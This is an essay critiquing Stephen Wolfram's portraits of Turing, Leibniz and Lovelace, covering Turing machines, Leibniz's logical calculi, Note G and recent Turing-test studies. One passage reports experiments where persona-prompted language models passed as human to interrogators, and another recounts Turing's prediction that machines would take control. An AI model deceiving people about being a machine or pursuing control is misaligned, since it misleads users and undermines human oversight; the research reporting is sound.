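# Stephen Wolfram's portraits of Turing, Leibniz, Lovelace and Minsky

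## The essays, and Wolfram's portrait of Alan Turing

Stephen Wolfram is a British-born physicist and software maker. He earned a doctorate in particle physics at 20 and began studying very small computer programs soon afterwards. He founded Wolfram Research, which released the mathematics software Mathematica in 1988 and the question-answering system Wolfram|Alpha in 2009. In a long and controversial book, *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that computation is the key to understanding the universe.

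Four of Wolfram's biographical essays are about people who thought about computation and thinking machines. He published *Happy Birthday, Alan Turing* (2010) on what would have been the English mathematician's 98th birthday, and revised it for the centenary as *Happy 100th Birthday, Alan Turing* (2012). In 2013 he wrote about Gottfried Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician. In December 2015 he published an essay on Ada Lovelace, who had described Charles Babbage's unbuilt mechanical computer in 1843. His essay on Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, came out in January 2016, just after Minsky's death.

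All four portraits appear in Wolfram's *Idea Makers* (2016), a 250-page book from his own publishing house. Its fifteen chapters cover sixteen people, including the physicist Richard Feynman and the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. When Wolfram announced the book on his website, he described his method as looking for "intellectual missing links", the small steps that led to an idea. He wrote that an idea that looks like a flash of inspiration almost always has a long history of such steps behind it, often beginning with a practical problem that somebody then generalized.

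*Science News* ran a short, favorable notice of the book, *'Idea Makers' tackles scientific thinkers' big ideas and personal lives*. Tony Mann's *Physics World* review, *Bright ideas and their architects* (2016), praised the writing and the archival research, especially in the long chapters on Lovelace, Leibniz and Ramanujan. But Mann found Wolfram's frequent guesses about how great thinkers would have appreciated his work "slightly overwhelming". One of his examples comes from the Turing chapter, where Wolfram imagines Turing campaigning for something like Wolfram|Alpha. Mann did not think Wolfram meant to congratulate himself, but he warned that the book gives a partial view of its subjects "in more than one sense of the adjective". The guesses are more prominent in the Turing essay than in the long chapters because it is short and rests on much less archival research.

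### The ideas behind the portraits

Wolfram judges all four people by a handful of ideas. The first is the Turing machine, an abstract computer that Turing devised. It has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction the head moves and the next state.

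Take a machine that adds one to a binary number, starting at the rightmost digit. It needs two rules:

- On a 1, write 0, move one cell left and apply the rules again.
- On a 0 or a blank, write 1 and stop.

If the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary, the machine changes the last 1 to 0, moves left, and changes the next 1 to 0. It then moves left again, changes the 0 there to 1, and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve.

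A Turing machine with s states and k symbols, which Wolfram calls colors, is an (s,k) machine. The smallest machines are few enough to list. A (2,2) machine needs four rules, one for each pair of state and color. If no rule halts the machine, each rule has 2 colors × 2 directions × 2 next states = 8 options, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 such machines.

A table of rules can be written as a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's table from its tape and works out, step by step, what that machine would do. Universal computation means that one fixed machine, given the right program, can carry out any computation that any other machine can. This is why a single laptop can run a word processor, a calculator and a chess program.

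Wolfram's own contribution starts from what he calls simple programs, very small sets of rules that he runs just to see what they do. In *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* (2017), he described this as experimenting in a "computational universe of possible programs". His favorite is rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of black and white cells that all update together. A cell turns black if its left neighbor is black or if at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbor is black, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. After a few hundred rows, much of the pattern looks random. In *Imagining the Future with A New Kind of Science* (2011), Wolfram called the discovery his "little Galileo moment", since people normally assume that complexity takes a lot of effort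 to make.

Wolfram drew the Principle of Computational Equivalence from such experiments. It is the claim that almost any system whose behavior is not obviously simple can do computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. If the principle is true, a brain, a computer and a turbulent fluid would all be equally sophisticated in this sense. The principle is a thesis that has not been proved as a theorem, and there is much room to disagree about which behavior counts as "not obviously simple".

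Computational language, the last of these ideas, is Wolfram's name for a formal language that describes things in the world so that a machine can compute with them. His example is his own Wolfram Language, in which Sin[x] takes the sine of a number and Blur, written the same way, blurs a picture. He wants to give cities, chemicals and images the kind of exact notation that numbers have in mathematics.

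### Turing as a near miss

Turing died in 1954, five years before Wolfram was born. Wolfram finds an "almost eerie parallel" between their interests. In the early 1980s he took up theories of biological growth and learned from a biography by Turing's mother that Turing had worked on the same subject. In 1989 he made a poster of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, and discovered that Turing had once held the record for computing its zeros. Turing had also written about reforming mathematical notation, another of Wolfram's concerns. Mathematica was released on June 23, Turing's birthday.

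The portrait centers on the universal machine of 1936, which Wolfram calls Turing's greatest achievement. Wolfram explains that Turing wanted to show what no systematic procedure in mathematics could do, and that universality was a step in that proof. Turing did not know how general his result was, since other models of computation, or brains, might have had different powers. It took several decades to establish that a wide range of models have exactly the same powers as his machines.

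The clearest example of Wolfram's method is his account of how this abstract work reached real computers. Engineers built the first machines largely without it, he writes, but the two were indirectly connected. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used Turing machines in a theoretical paper about computation in the brain. The mathematician John von Neumann read that paper and drew on it when he recommended how to build and program computers.

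As far as Wolfram can tell, Turing never simulated a Turing machine on a computer, and the rest of the essay builds on this observation. Turing used the machines to prove general principles and did not study them in their own right. When he modeled biological growth, he went straight to differential equations, which describe smooth change. Wolfram ran his first explicit Turing machine only in 1991, and soon found that even simple ones produce immensely complex behavior. He fully expects that Turing, given another few decades and easy access to computers, would have discovered this long before he did. In *What Alan Turing Might Have Discovered* (2016), a chapter in a scholarly volume on Turing, Wolfram goes further and suspects that all three of his own large projects point in directions Turing might have taken.

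Nobody can check a guess of that kind, but Turing left a clue, which Wolfram does not use, about the differential equations. In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence he called machines that jump between definite states a convenient fiction, because "everything really moves continuously", and he said flatly that the nervous system is not such a machine. He evidently thought of discreteness as a property of computers and not of nature. If so, differential equations were the obvious tool for biology, and a faster computer alone would not have made him look for another.

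Wolfram returned to Turing in 2019, in *A Book from Alan Turing… and a Mysterious Piece of Paper*. A former teacher had given him Turing's copy of a quantum mechanics textbook by Paul Dirac, with a loose page of lambda calculus inside. Lambda calculus is a notation for functions that the logician Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s, and it can express the same computations as Turing machines. Wolfram decoded much of the page with short pieces of Wolfram Language and compared the handwriting with samples from several candidates. Eventually a logician who had studied under Turing's student Robin Gandy recognized the handwriting as Gandy's, and a handwriting examiner agreed. In his 2012 portrait, Wolfram had credited Turing with inventing the idea of universal computation, but in this essay he noted that Moses Schönfinkel's combinators, a symbolic system from 1920, had in hindsight anticipated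 it.

### The encyclopaedia and the child machine

A passage in both the 2010 and 2012 versions of the birthday essay misreads Turing's 1950 paper. According to Wolfram, Turing discusses programming the contents of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* into a machine, "which he estimates should take 60 workers 50 years". Wolfram then wonders what Turing would have made of Wolfram|Alpha, which he says has so far taken slightly less effort.

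In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set out to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a less vague one. He proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

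Near the end he asked how large a program for this game would have to be. He guessed that 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough. To give a sense of scale, he added in parentheses that the eleventh edition of the *Britannica* has a capacity of 2 × 10⁹. That is all he said about the encyclopaedia. He went on to the labor. He himself produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

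60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

The total matches the size of the program for the imitation game. At the same rate, the *Britannica* would have needed about 110 workers. The fifty years also come from the game, because Turing had predicted that machines would succeed at it in about that time.

Turing did not recommend the plan either. He wrote next, "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed a child machine. He would program something like a child's mind and teach it, rather than program an adult mind. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The experimenter would build one such machine, see how well it learned, and try another. The experimenter's judgment would speed up this kind of evolution. Teaching would rely partly on rewards and punishments. A punishment signal makes the events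 just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. Turing had taught one simple machine a few things this way, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing also saw that if a teacher uses only rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of signals the teacher sends. So he wanted a second channel, in which the teacher gives orders in a symbolic language.

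Turing considered a version of the child machine with a complete system of logical inference built in. Its store would hold mostly definitions and propositions, each with a status such as established fact, conjecture or statement by an authority. This somewhat resembles a knowledge system like Wolfram|Alpha, which gives Wolfram's side some support. But Turing offered the design as one option for a machine that would be taught, and he did not choose between it and a simpler one. He had just set aside the approach of writing out all the content by hand.

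### What Turing expected of small programs

Wolfram's other doubtful claim is that only luck would have led Turing to discover that simple rules produce complex behavior. He says Turing might easily have made the discovery, except that his intuition "would have told him that no such phenomenon was possible".

Turing had written a small program whose behavior he considered unpredictable. He cites it in reply to the argument that humans cannot be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. He asks how anyone would know that there are no such rules, and offers the program as a demonstration. It runs on the Manchester computer and uses only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it replies with another within two seconds. Turing would "defy anyone" to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they had not yet tried.

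This falls short of a counterexample. Turing's challenger sees only the inputs and outputs and has to work out a hidden program from them, whereas Wolfram's claim is about rules that are fully known. Anyone can learn rule 30 in a minute and still be unable to say what row one million looks like without running it or doing something equally laborious. Rule 30 is also smaller than Turing's program. It takes eight binary digits to specify, one for each possible coloring of a cell and its two neighbors. Turing presumably wrote his program to be baffling, whereas Wolfram was startled by complexity that nobody had designed.

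Turing comes closer later in the paper, when he answers what he calls Lady Lovelace's objection, that a machine does only what people know how to order it to do. He writes that most of the programs people could put into a machine would make it do something they could not make sense of, or would regard as completely random. This includes programs whose text the programmer has in hand, so Turing's intuition did not rule out complex behavior from known rules. But he never says that the rules can be tiny, and he shows no curiosity about the programs whose behavior makes no sense. He sees intelligent behavior as a slight departure from the discipline of ordinary computation, and random behavior and pointless loops as things a designer has to avoid. Wolfram is therefore probably right that Turing would not have gone looking for rule 30, but the more likely reason is that Turing took such behavior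 for granted and thought it useless.

### The imitation game after 2012

Wolfram wrote in 2012 that Turing "would probably be disappointed" that there was still no full human-like artificial intelligence sixty years after he proposed his test. That was a fair description of AI in 2012. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questions. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this figure was a prediction, not the test's pass mark.

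Machines have now far exceeded it. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The machines were large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators were paying attention. The researchers prompted some of the models to play a shy young person who uses slang. After these 1,023 games, they ran a second experiment of 396 games, each lasting a full fifteen minutes.

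| Machine | Persona prompt | Time limit | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 min | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 min | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 min | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 min | 36% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 5 min | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 min | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 min | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 min | 56% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 15 min | 17% |

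Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with the persona were therefore right only 27 percent of the time, far below Turing's 70 percent. The obvious worry is that this result depends on the prompt, since the researchers wrote the character that the machine played. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, avoided this problem by having ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role prompt. They ran the game in Finnish, with no time limit, and expected the model to fail. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. There is no sign here that judges could tell the difference, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to do so. Judges who relied on style, and took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, did worse than chance.

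Wellyanto and colleagues set an even harder task. Their system, which drew on ten years of private messages, had to pass as one of the paper's authors in front of that author's friends and colleagues. Interrogators picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, which can't be distinguished from guessing with so few rounds.

It is unclear whether any of this amounts to the "full human-like" intelligence Wolfram had in mind. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12 percent of games and mostly made small talk, so they read the test as a measure of humanlikeness more than of intelligence. Turing's narrower forecast came true about a quarter of a century late. He was also closer to right about the method than Wolfram's account suggests. The systems that now win the game learned from examples and reward signals, using far more text than any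 child reads, rather than being programmed by hand by a team of sixty.

Turing expected machines of this kind to do more than converse. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion program, he said that thinking machines would surpass human abilities, would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Wolfram doesn't mention this prediction in either the birthday essay or the 2019 one.

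## Gottfried Leibniz: a language in which reasoning becomes calculation

Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) spent forty years as a counselor at the court of Hanover. He invented calculus independently of Isaac Newton, wrote on law, theology and logic, designed pumps for silver mines, and left about 200,000 pages of manuscript. Wolfram described his visit to the Hanover archive that holds them in *Dropping In on Gottfried Leibniz* (2013). He had always found Leibniz confusing because his many pursuits seemed unrelated, but in the essay he argues that much of the work had a single goal, which was to build something like Mathematica and Wolfram|Alpha, "though three centuries too early".

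### The plan and its notation

Around 1300 the philosopher Ramon Llull had combined signs for concepts on paper circles, which were supposed to test arguments mechanically. Leibniz took up the idea in a thesis he wrote at 20, and over the following years he developed it into a plan with three steps:

1. Break every concept down into simple ones, so that "human" becomes "rational animal".
2. Give each simple concept a sign, and write a complex concept by combining the signs of its parts. This system of signs is the characteristica universalis.
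3. Draw conclusions by applying fixed rules to the signs, as people do in algebra. The rules make up the calculus ratiocinator.

Leibniz hoped people would then settle controversies by calculating, as Stanford University's *Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz* explains. He meant the plan to cover every field, including medicine and theology. In his law thesis, he had already tried to resolve "perplexing" cases using logic and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting combinations.

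Wolfram thinks mathematicians have rarely treated notation as a central issue. His exceptions are the founders of modern logic in the late 1800s, himself, and Leibniz, who in 1675 introduced the signs d and ∫ that calculus students still use. Good notation reduces the reasoning people have to do. In Leibniz's calculus, the rule dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx looks like canceling a fraction, so a student can apply it without thinking through the proof. Wolfram suspects that Leibniz succeeded in mathematics largely because he chose his notation so carefully. In a later essay, Wolfram, who designed the Wolfram Language, says that ideas did not enter his own thinking until the language gave him a way to express them.

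### Concepts as numbers

In April 1679 Leibniz tried using numbers as signs for concepts. Wolfgang Lenzen, a German historian of logic, quotes his example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz: Logic* (2014). If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human" is 2 × 3 = 6. "All humans are animals" is true because 2 divides 6. In general, "every S is P" is true when the number for P divides the number for S, since the concept S then contains the concept P.

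Reasoning becomes arithmetic if each concept has a number and "all A are B" means that B's number divides A's. Suppose "animal" is 2, "human" is 6, and "Greek" is 42, which is 6 times 7. Since 2 divides 6 and 6 divides 42, 2 must divide 42, so all Greeks are animals.

The scheme ran into trouble with "some". Leibniz first proposed that "some S are P" is true when either number divides the other. But if "musical" is 11, neither 6 nor 11 divides the other, and "some humans are musical" comes out false. He then gave each concept a pair of numbers with no common factor. The first is easiest to read as what the concept includes, and the second as what it excludes. With 5 for "mineral", a few concepts might look like this:

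| Concept | Includes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 2 | 5 |
| human | 6 | 5 |
| stone | 5 | 2 |
| musical | 11 | 1 |

"Every S is P" now requires each number for P to divide the matching number for S. "No S is P" is true when the number for what one concept includes shares a factor with the number for what the other excludes. The 6 for "human" and the 2 for "stone" share the factor 2, so no human is a stone. The numbers for "human" and "musical" share no factor in this way, so "no human is musical" is false and "some humans are musical" is true.

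Leibniz apparently hoped that people would one day discover the true number for every concept. In these papers he aimed only to test inferences. An inference is valid if no choice of numbers makes its premises true and its conclusion false. In 1951 the logician Jan Łukasiewicz showed that this test accepts exactly the syllogisms (traditional two-premise arguments) that logicians commonly regard as valid. But Leibniz never found a way to handle negative concepts such as "not-animal".

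Wolfram describes only the simpler scheme and calls it a "near miss" with universal computation, because Leibniz encoded attributes and not operations. Wolfram's point also applies to the pairs of numbers. Leibniz's numbers stand for humans and stones, but the person doing the sum has to supply the instruction to divide one by another, whereas a universal machine reads it from the tape. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel assigned numbers to the symbols of logic, including "not" and "or", and then to whole formulas and proofs, so whether a proof is correct became a question about numbers.

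### Did Leibniz have a notation for logic?

Wolfram was surprised that Leibniz "apparently did not invent similar notation for logical operations". According to Wolfram, Leibniz wrote the Latin words *vel* and *et* for "or" and "and", and used the abbreviations U.A. and P.A. for the modern ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). But the abbreviations probably stood for "universal affirmative" and "particular affirmative", which in the logic of the time were whole propositions ("every S is P" and "some S is P"), not quantifiers.

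Lenzen shows that Leibniz had more notation than this. Between about 1679 and 1690 he drafted several calculi in which letters stand for concepts and two letters side by side stand for their combination. "Every A is B" becomes A = AB, which means that combining A with B adds nothing to A. For example, every human is an animal, so "human animal" is the same concept as "human". In another draft he used plus and minus signs, with the law A + A = A. He explained that four coins and another four make eight, but four coins and the same four counted again do not.

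Lenzen goes further and credits Leibniz with an algebra of concepts equivalent to the one George Boole published in the 19th century. Lenzen assembled the system from many fragments, restricted two laws that Leibniz had stated too broadly, and needed one extra principle to make the equivalence exact. Other historians credit Leibniz with much less. William and Martha Kneale wrote in their standard history of logic (1962) that he never produced a calculus covering even the whole theory of the syllogism.

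Wolfram's claim is therefore too strong. Leibniz did calculate with signs for logical relations, although he wrote "not" as a word and had no sign for "or" in this algebra. But he never settled on one set of signs or published any of these drafts, so none of his logical signs became standard as ∫ did.

### The calculator and binary arithmetic

Leibniz also tried to mechanize ordinary arithmetic. Blaise Pascal's calculator of 1642 could add and subtract, and Leibniz wanted one that could also multiply and divide. He showed an imperfect version in London in 1673 and kept adjusting the design for more than forty years. Wolfram estimates that Leibniz spent over a million dollars on it in today's money. In *Leibniz on Binary*, Strickland and Lewis (2022) doubt it ever worked reliably. An engineer who tried to repair the surviving machine after its rediscovery in 1879 concluded that it had probably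 never worked.

Binary arithmetic was more successful. Leibniz developed it in the late 1670s, and Wolfram writes that he saw how to build a binary calculator but "appears to have thought that only base 10 could actually be useful". Leibniz's manuscripts contradict that claim about base 10. One from about 1679 appears in Strickland and Lewis's collection as "Binary Progression Is for Theory, Sedecimal for Practice". Sedecimal is base 16, now called hexadecimal. In *Leibniz on Number Systems*, Lloyd Strickland explains that Leibniz preferred bases 12 and 16 to base 10 for practical work because they make numbers shorter. For example, the year 1679 becomes 68F in modern hexadecimal. Leibniz was nevertheless content to keep base 10 because everyone was used to it.

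Wolfram is right that Leibniz did not want people to do everyday sums in binary. Still, in the last year of his life Leibniz sketched a practical use for it, a clock that gave the hour in raised and hollow binary dots so that people could read it by touch in the dark.

Wolfram also repeats one of Leibniz's mistakes when he says Leibniz realized that binary numbers were at the core of the *I Ching*, the ancient Chinese book of divination. A Jesuit missionary, Joachim Bouvet, suggested this to Leibniz, relying on an eleventh-century arrangement of the book's 64 figures. Strickland points out that the older traditional arrangement does not put the binary numbers in any order.

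### Why Leibniz missed universal computation

Wolfram's main explanation is that Leibniz "didn't take discrete systems quite seriously enough". Discrete mathematics deals with separate items such as whole numbers and symbols. Leibniz called results in combinatorics "self-evident" and thought that only continuous mathematics, which deals with smooth change, needed a calculus of its own. Wolfram adds that Leibniz never seems to have applied the idea of a function to discrete mathematics. Doing so might have led him to ask what basic elements all functions could be built from.

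Strickland's evidence makes the first part of this hard to accept. Leibniz wrote more than a hundred manuscripts on binary, most of them with no practical purpose. He used it to study prime numbers, and he proved the result now known as Fermat's little theorem, that any odd prime n divides 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. He also filled dozens of pages with number patterns. If the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on are written in binary one below another, the last column repeats 01, the third from the right repeats 0010, and the fourth repeats 00010100. Leibniz wanted general laws for such columns, so that he could find any term directly. He also hoped to find a law in the binary digits of π, and kept that hope after the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli sent him a long string of binary digits with no visible pattern.

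This looks quite like Wolfram's own experiments with simple programs. The difference seems to be that Leibniz expected to find a hidden law behind an irregular sequence, whereas Wolfram took the irregularity of rule 30 as the discovery. The narrower point about functions still holds, since nothing in Strickland's account suggests that Leibniz looked for a set of elements from which to build every procedure.

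Wolfram's other explanation is that Leibniz was "trying too hard to be practical", meaning that, like Newton, he wanted to work out the actual physics of the world and neglected purely formal systems. This is the weakest claim in the essay. The binary manuscripts are mostly a study of a formal system, and Wolfram himself later contrasts a "quintessentially practical" Newton with a more philosophical Leibniz. Wolfram is judging Leibniz with hindsight, a temptation the computer scientist William Gasarch describes in his *Review of Leibniz on Binary*. When Gasarch reads old papers, he wonders how people missed the next "obvious" steps, then reminds himself that they are obvious only because he knows where the work led.

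Wolfram concludes that much of what Leibniz attempted "stands isolated", with no direct line to modern computation. This is a reasonable view of his logic. Most of his papers on logic stayed in the archive until 1903, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Influence on 19th Century Logic*, scholars still dispute whether they influenced Boole and his successors at all. The view fits his work on binary less well. Three people invented binary independently in the 17th century, and Strickland finds that only Leibniz influenced its later development and its adoption by early computer engineers.

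### From contracts to an AI constitution

Wolfram returned to the plan in October 2016, a month before the 300th anniversary of Leibniz's death, this time hoping to carry it out. In *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution*, he proposed a "symbolic discourse language" for everyday human affairs, starting with law. He claimed that Leibniz had "never really tried" to construct such a language, which understates Leibniz's more than a decade of work on the rules of reasoning.

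Wolfram's example is the sentence "you should eat a banana". In 2016 the Wolfram Language had a definition of a banana but no meaningful way to represent "you", "should" or "eat". A designer would choose one standard meaning for each, such as "ingestion of food by a person (or animal)" for "eat", and drop the others. Wolfram accepts that this would lose nuance. He wants to capture *some* meaning that a machine can compute with, and does not claim it is the true one.

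A contract in this language would be a program. Lawyers could run it on thousands of imagined situations, look for loopholes, or check whether two contracts are equivalent. No general procedure can answer every such question, but Wolfram expects most of the ones people actually ask to be manageable. In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*, from the same month, he said that what Leibniz wanted was now "within sight".

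People could use the same language to tell AIs what they want. Someone who sends an AI to get cookies from the store does not want it to steal them, so the AI needs a code of conduct, which Wolfram calls an AI constitution, as well as an order. He doubts it could be short. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2018) he noted that even "be nice to humans" is very complicated to define. His deeper reason is what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that for many systems, such as rule 30, running them is about the quickest way to find out what they do. Nobody could check in advance everything a set of rules would lead to, so any constitution would have unintended consequences.

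Wolfram also does not think there is a single correct constitution for AIs. Someone who wants an AI to maximize happiness, for example, has to choose between average happiness and total happiness across a population, and mathematics can't settle that choice. He therefore expects many constitutions, perhaps for groups of people with similar values. He also worries that rules fixed permanently around 2020 would bind people whose values had since changed.

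Even with a better language, the program could not establish by calculation alone whether someone has kept a contract. If a contract requires a certain person to do a job personally, the program can work out what follows from that, but something still has to judge from cameras and other sensors whether the person did it. Wolfram gives this task to a neural network, a system that learns from examples, and admits that nobody can expect to read its reasoning. Applying the exact rule therefore depends on an inexact judgment. An AI constitution would have the same problem with words like "harm".

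### A formal language alongside language models

In 2016 Wolfram considered whether machine learning could supply the meanings automatically. Programs could already arrange words in a mathematical space by how people used them, but he thought such spaces were a poor model of how concepts relate. He concluded that people would have to design the core of the language. He also wrote that general conversation with machines tended to turn into "party tricks".

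Language models have made much of this outdated. They can hold the conversations that Turing's game requires, and they respond to requests containing "you", "should" and "eat" without anyone having defined those words for them. Wolfram's conclusion was about a formal language for people to use, which the models have not produced. But they have removed one of his main reasons for wanting it, which was that humans and machines needed a specially built language to understand each other.

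Wolfram replies that understanding is not enough. In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (2026), he describes what language models do as impressive, broad and in many ways human-like, but "not precise". He now offers the Wolfram Language as a tool for the models to use, a method his company calls computation-augmented generation. The more familiar retrieval-augmented generation gives a model passages from existing documents, while Wolfram's method lets the model request a new computation and use the result. Each answer comes with the code that produced it, so a person can inspect the steps. Version 15 of the language, launched in June 2026, included an extended form of this method and a built-in AI assistant.

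This is a smaller role than the one Wolfram proposed in 2016. The language model now does much of what Leibniz intended the characteristica universalis to do, by turning what people mean into something a machine can use, and the formal language does the calculating. Even for calculating, the formal language has competitors, because models can also write and run programs in general-purpose languages. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, one user reported finding no task that a research agent could do with Wolfram|Alpha but not with Google and Python. Another replied that any programming language can in theory do the same computations, and that Wolfram's might be more efficient or easier for people to read. One user's experience is thin evidence, and Wolfram has a product to sell. Still, readability is the better argument for his language, particularly for contracts and AI constitutions,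 where people need to check what they have agreed to.

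## Ada Lovelace: the Analytical Engine and what a machine can originate

In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a machine that could carry out any sequence of arithmetical steps. He never built it or published a proper account of it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published the best account of what it could do.

Some people regard Lovelace as a great hero of computing, and others as an overrated minor figure. In *Untangling the Tale of Ada Lovelace*, Wolfram (2015) tried to find out which view is right. He read her letters to Babbage in the British Library, other papers in Oxford and New York, and Babbage's drafts and diagrams. He concluded that Babbage did all the engineering, but that Lovelace understood the Analytical Engine more abstractly than Babbage did.

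### Two engines

Babbage's earlier machine, the Difference Engine, could only add. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, differ by 1, 3, 5 and 7, and those differences always grow by 2. A machine that starts with 0, 1 and 2 can produce every later square by adding. The engine had seven columns of numbered wheels, enough to tabulate any formula with powers up to the sixth. Its users had to work out the starting numbers themselves.

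The Analytical Engine, which Babbage began to design around 1833, had two main parts. The store held numbers on columns of wheels, and Lovelace expected at least two hundred columns. The mill could add, subtract, multiply and divide. Punched cards, an idea Babbage took from the Jacquard loom, controlled both parts.

Rojas (2024), in *Unconventional Universal Computation in Babbage's Analytical Engine*, describes how a program would have worked. Operation cards set the operation the mill performed, and a separate string of variable cards specified the columns to use. To add columns 1 and 2 and put the answer in column 3, the programmer needed one operation card for addition, plus variable cards to send each number to the mill and bring back the result. Reading a column reset it to zero, so the programmer had to save any number needed again. The engine could also test whether a column held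 zero and, if it did, rewind both strings of cards by a set amount. This let a program repeat a group of steps until a counter ran out.

### The summer of 1843

Lovelace, the daughter of the poet Lord Byron, met Babbage in 1833, when she was 17, and soon afterwards saw a working piece of the Difference Engine. From 1840 she studied calculus with Augustus De Morgan, a professor of mathematics in London. That year Babbage lectured on the Analytical Engine in Turin, and a young engineer, Luigi Menabrea, published an account of it in French in 1842. Lovelace translated the article and added seven Notes, labeled A to G, that were three times as long as the article itself. They appeared in August 1843 under her initials.

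In *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*, Fuegi and Francis (2003) follow the work through Lovelace and Babbage's letters to each other, sometimes several in a day. The partnership nearly broke down at the end, when Babbage wanted to attach an unsigned attack on the British government, which had just withdrawn its support for his engines. Lovelace refused and had the printer go ahead without it.

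On August 14 Lovelace sent Babbage a long letter offering to bring him, within a year or two, proposals for getting the engine built, if he would let her and others run the business while he gave his whole attention to the engineering. Wolfram compares this to a chief executive recruiting a chief technology officer. Babbage noted on the letter that he had seen her and "refused all the conditions".

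They were soon friends again, but she was ill for much of her remaining life and died in 1852 at 36. Wolfram has no doubt that the engine would have been built if she had stayed healthy and taken over the project. Taking it over would have been the harder part, because Babbage had turned her down while she was still well enough to do the job, and she would have had to find the money elsewhere.

### Computing the Bernoulli numbers

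Note G contains the most famous part of her work, a plan for computing the Bernoulli numbers. These numbers appear in formulas for sums of powers. For example, 1² + 2² + … + m² equals m³/3 + m²/2 + m/6, and the 1/6 in the last term is a Bernoulli number. Lovelace numbered the ones she wanted B₁, B₃, B₅ and so on (mathematicians now call them B₂, B₄ and B₆). She chose a fairly complicated method on purpose, to show what the engine could do:

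0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + A₅B₅ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

The A's depend only on n:

- A₀ = −½ × (2n − 1)/(2n + 1)
- A₁ = 2n/2
- A₃ = 2n(2n − 1)(2n − 2)/(2 × 3 × 4)

Each later A has two more factors above and below the line. Setting n to 1, 2 and 3 in turn gives the first three numbers:

- For n = 1, 0 = −1/6 + B₁, so B₁ = 1/6.
- For n = 2, 0 = −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B₃, so B₃ = −1/30.
- For n = 3, 0 = −5/14 + 3 × 1/6 + 5 × (−1/30) + B₅, so B₅ = 1/42.

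Lovelace's table sets out the next case, n = 4, as 25 numbered operations:

| Operations | What they do |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Work out A₀ |
| 7 | Check whether n is 1, in which case the answer is ready |
| 8–11 | Add A₁B₁ |
| 12 | Check whether n is 2 |
| 13–22 | Work out A₃, multiply it by B₃ and add the result |
| 23 | Check whether n is 3; if n is larger, repeat 13–23 for the next term |
| 24–25 | Store the answer in a new column and add 1 to n |

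For n = 4, the engine goes through operations 13 to 23 twice, so it performs 36 operations to compute B₇ = −1/30. It can then start again with n = 5. The plan therefore has one loop inside another, as Misa's *Comment on: "Was Ada Lovelace Actually the First Programmer?"* (2022) points out.

The division in operation 4 of the printed table is upside down. It divides 2n + 1 by 2n − 1, which for n = 4 gives 9/7 instead of 7/9. If every other step and sign were right, the engine would produce 139/630 instead of −1/30. It is unclear whether Lovelace, Babbage or the printer made the mistake.

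Wolfram makes a mistake of his own when he says that higher Bernoulli numbers need no more storage, "just more operations". The formula uses every earlier Bernoulli number, so the engine has to keep them all, as Lovelace herself says. The computation starts from n + 2 numbers, which are 1, 2, n and the n − 1 Bernoulli numbers already found. Only the number of columns for intermediate results stays the same, at ten.

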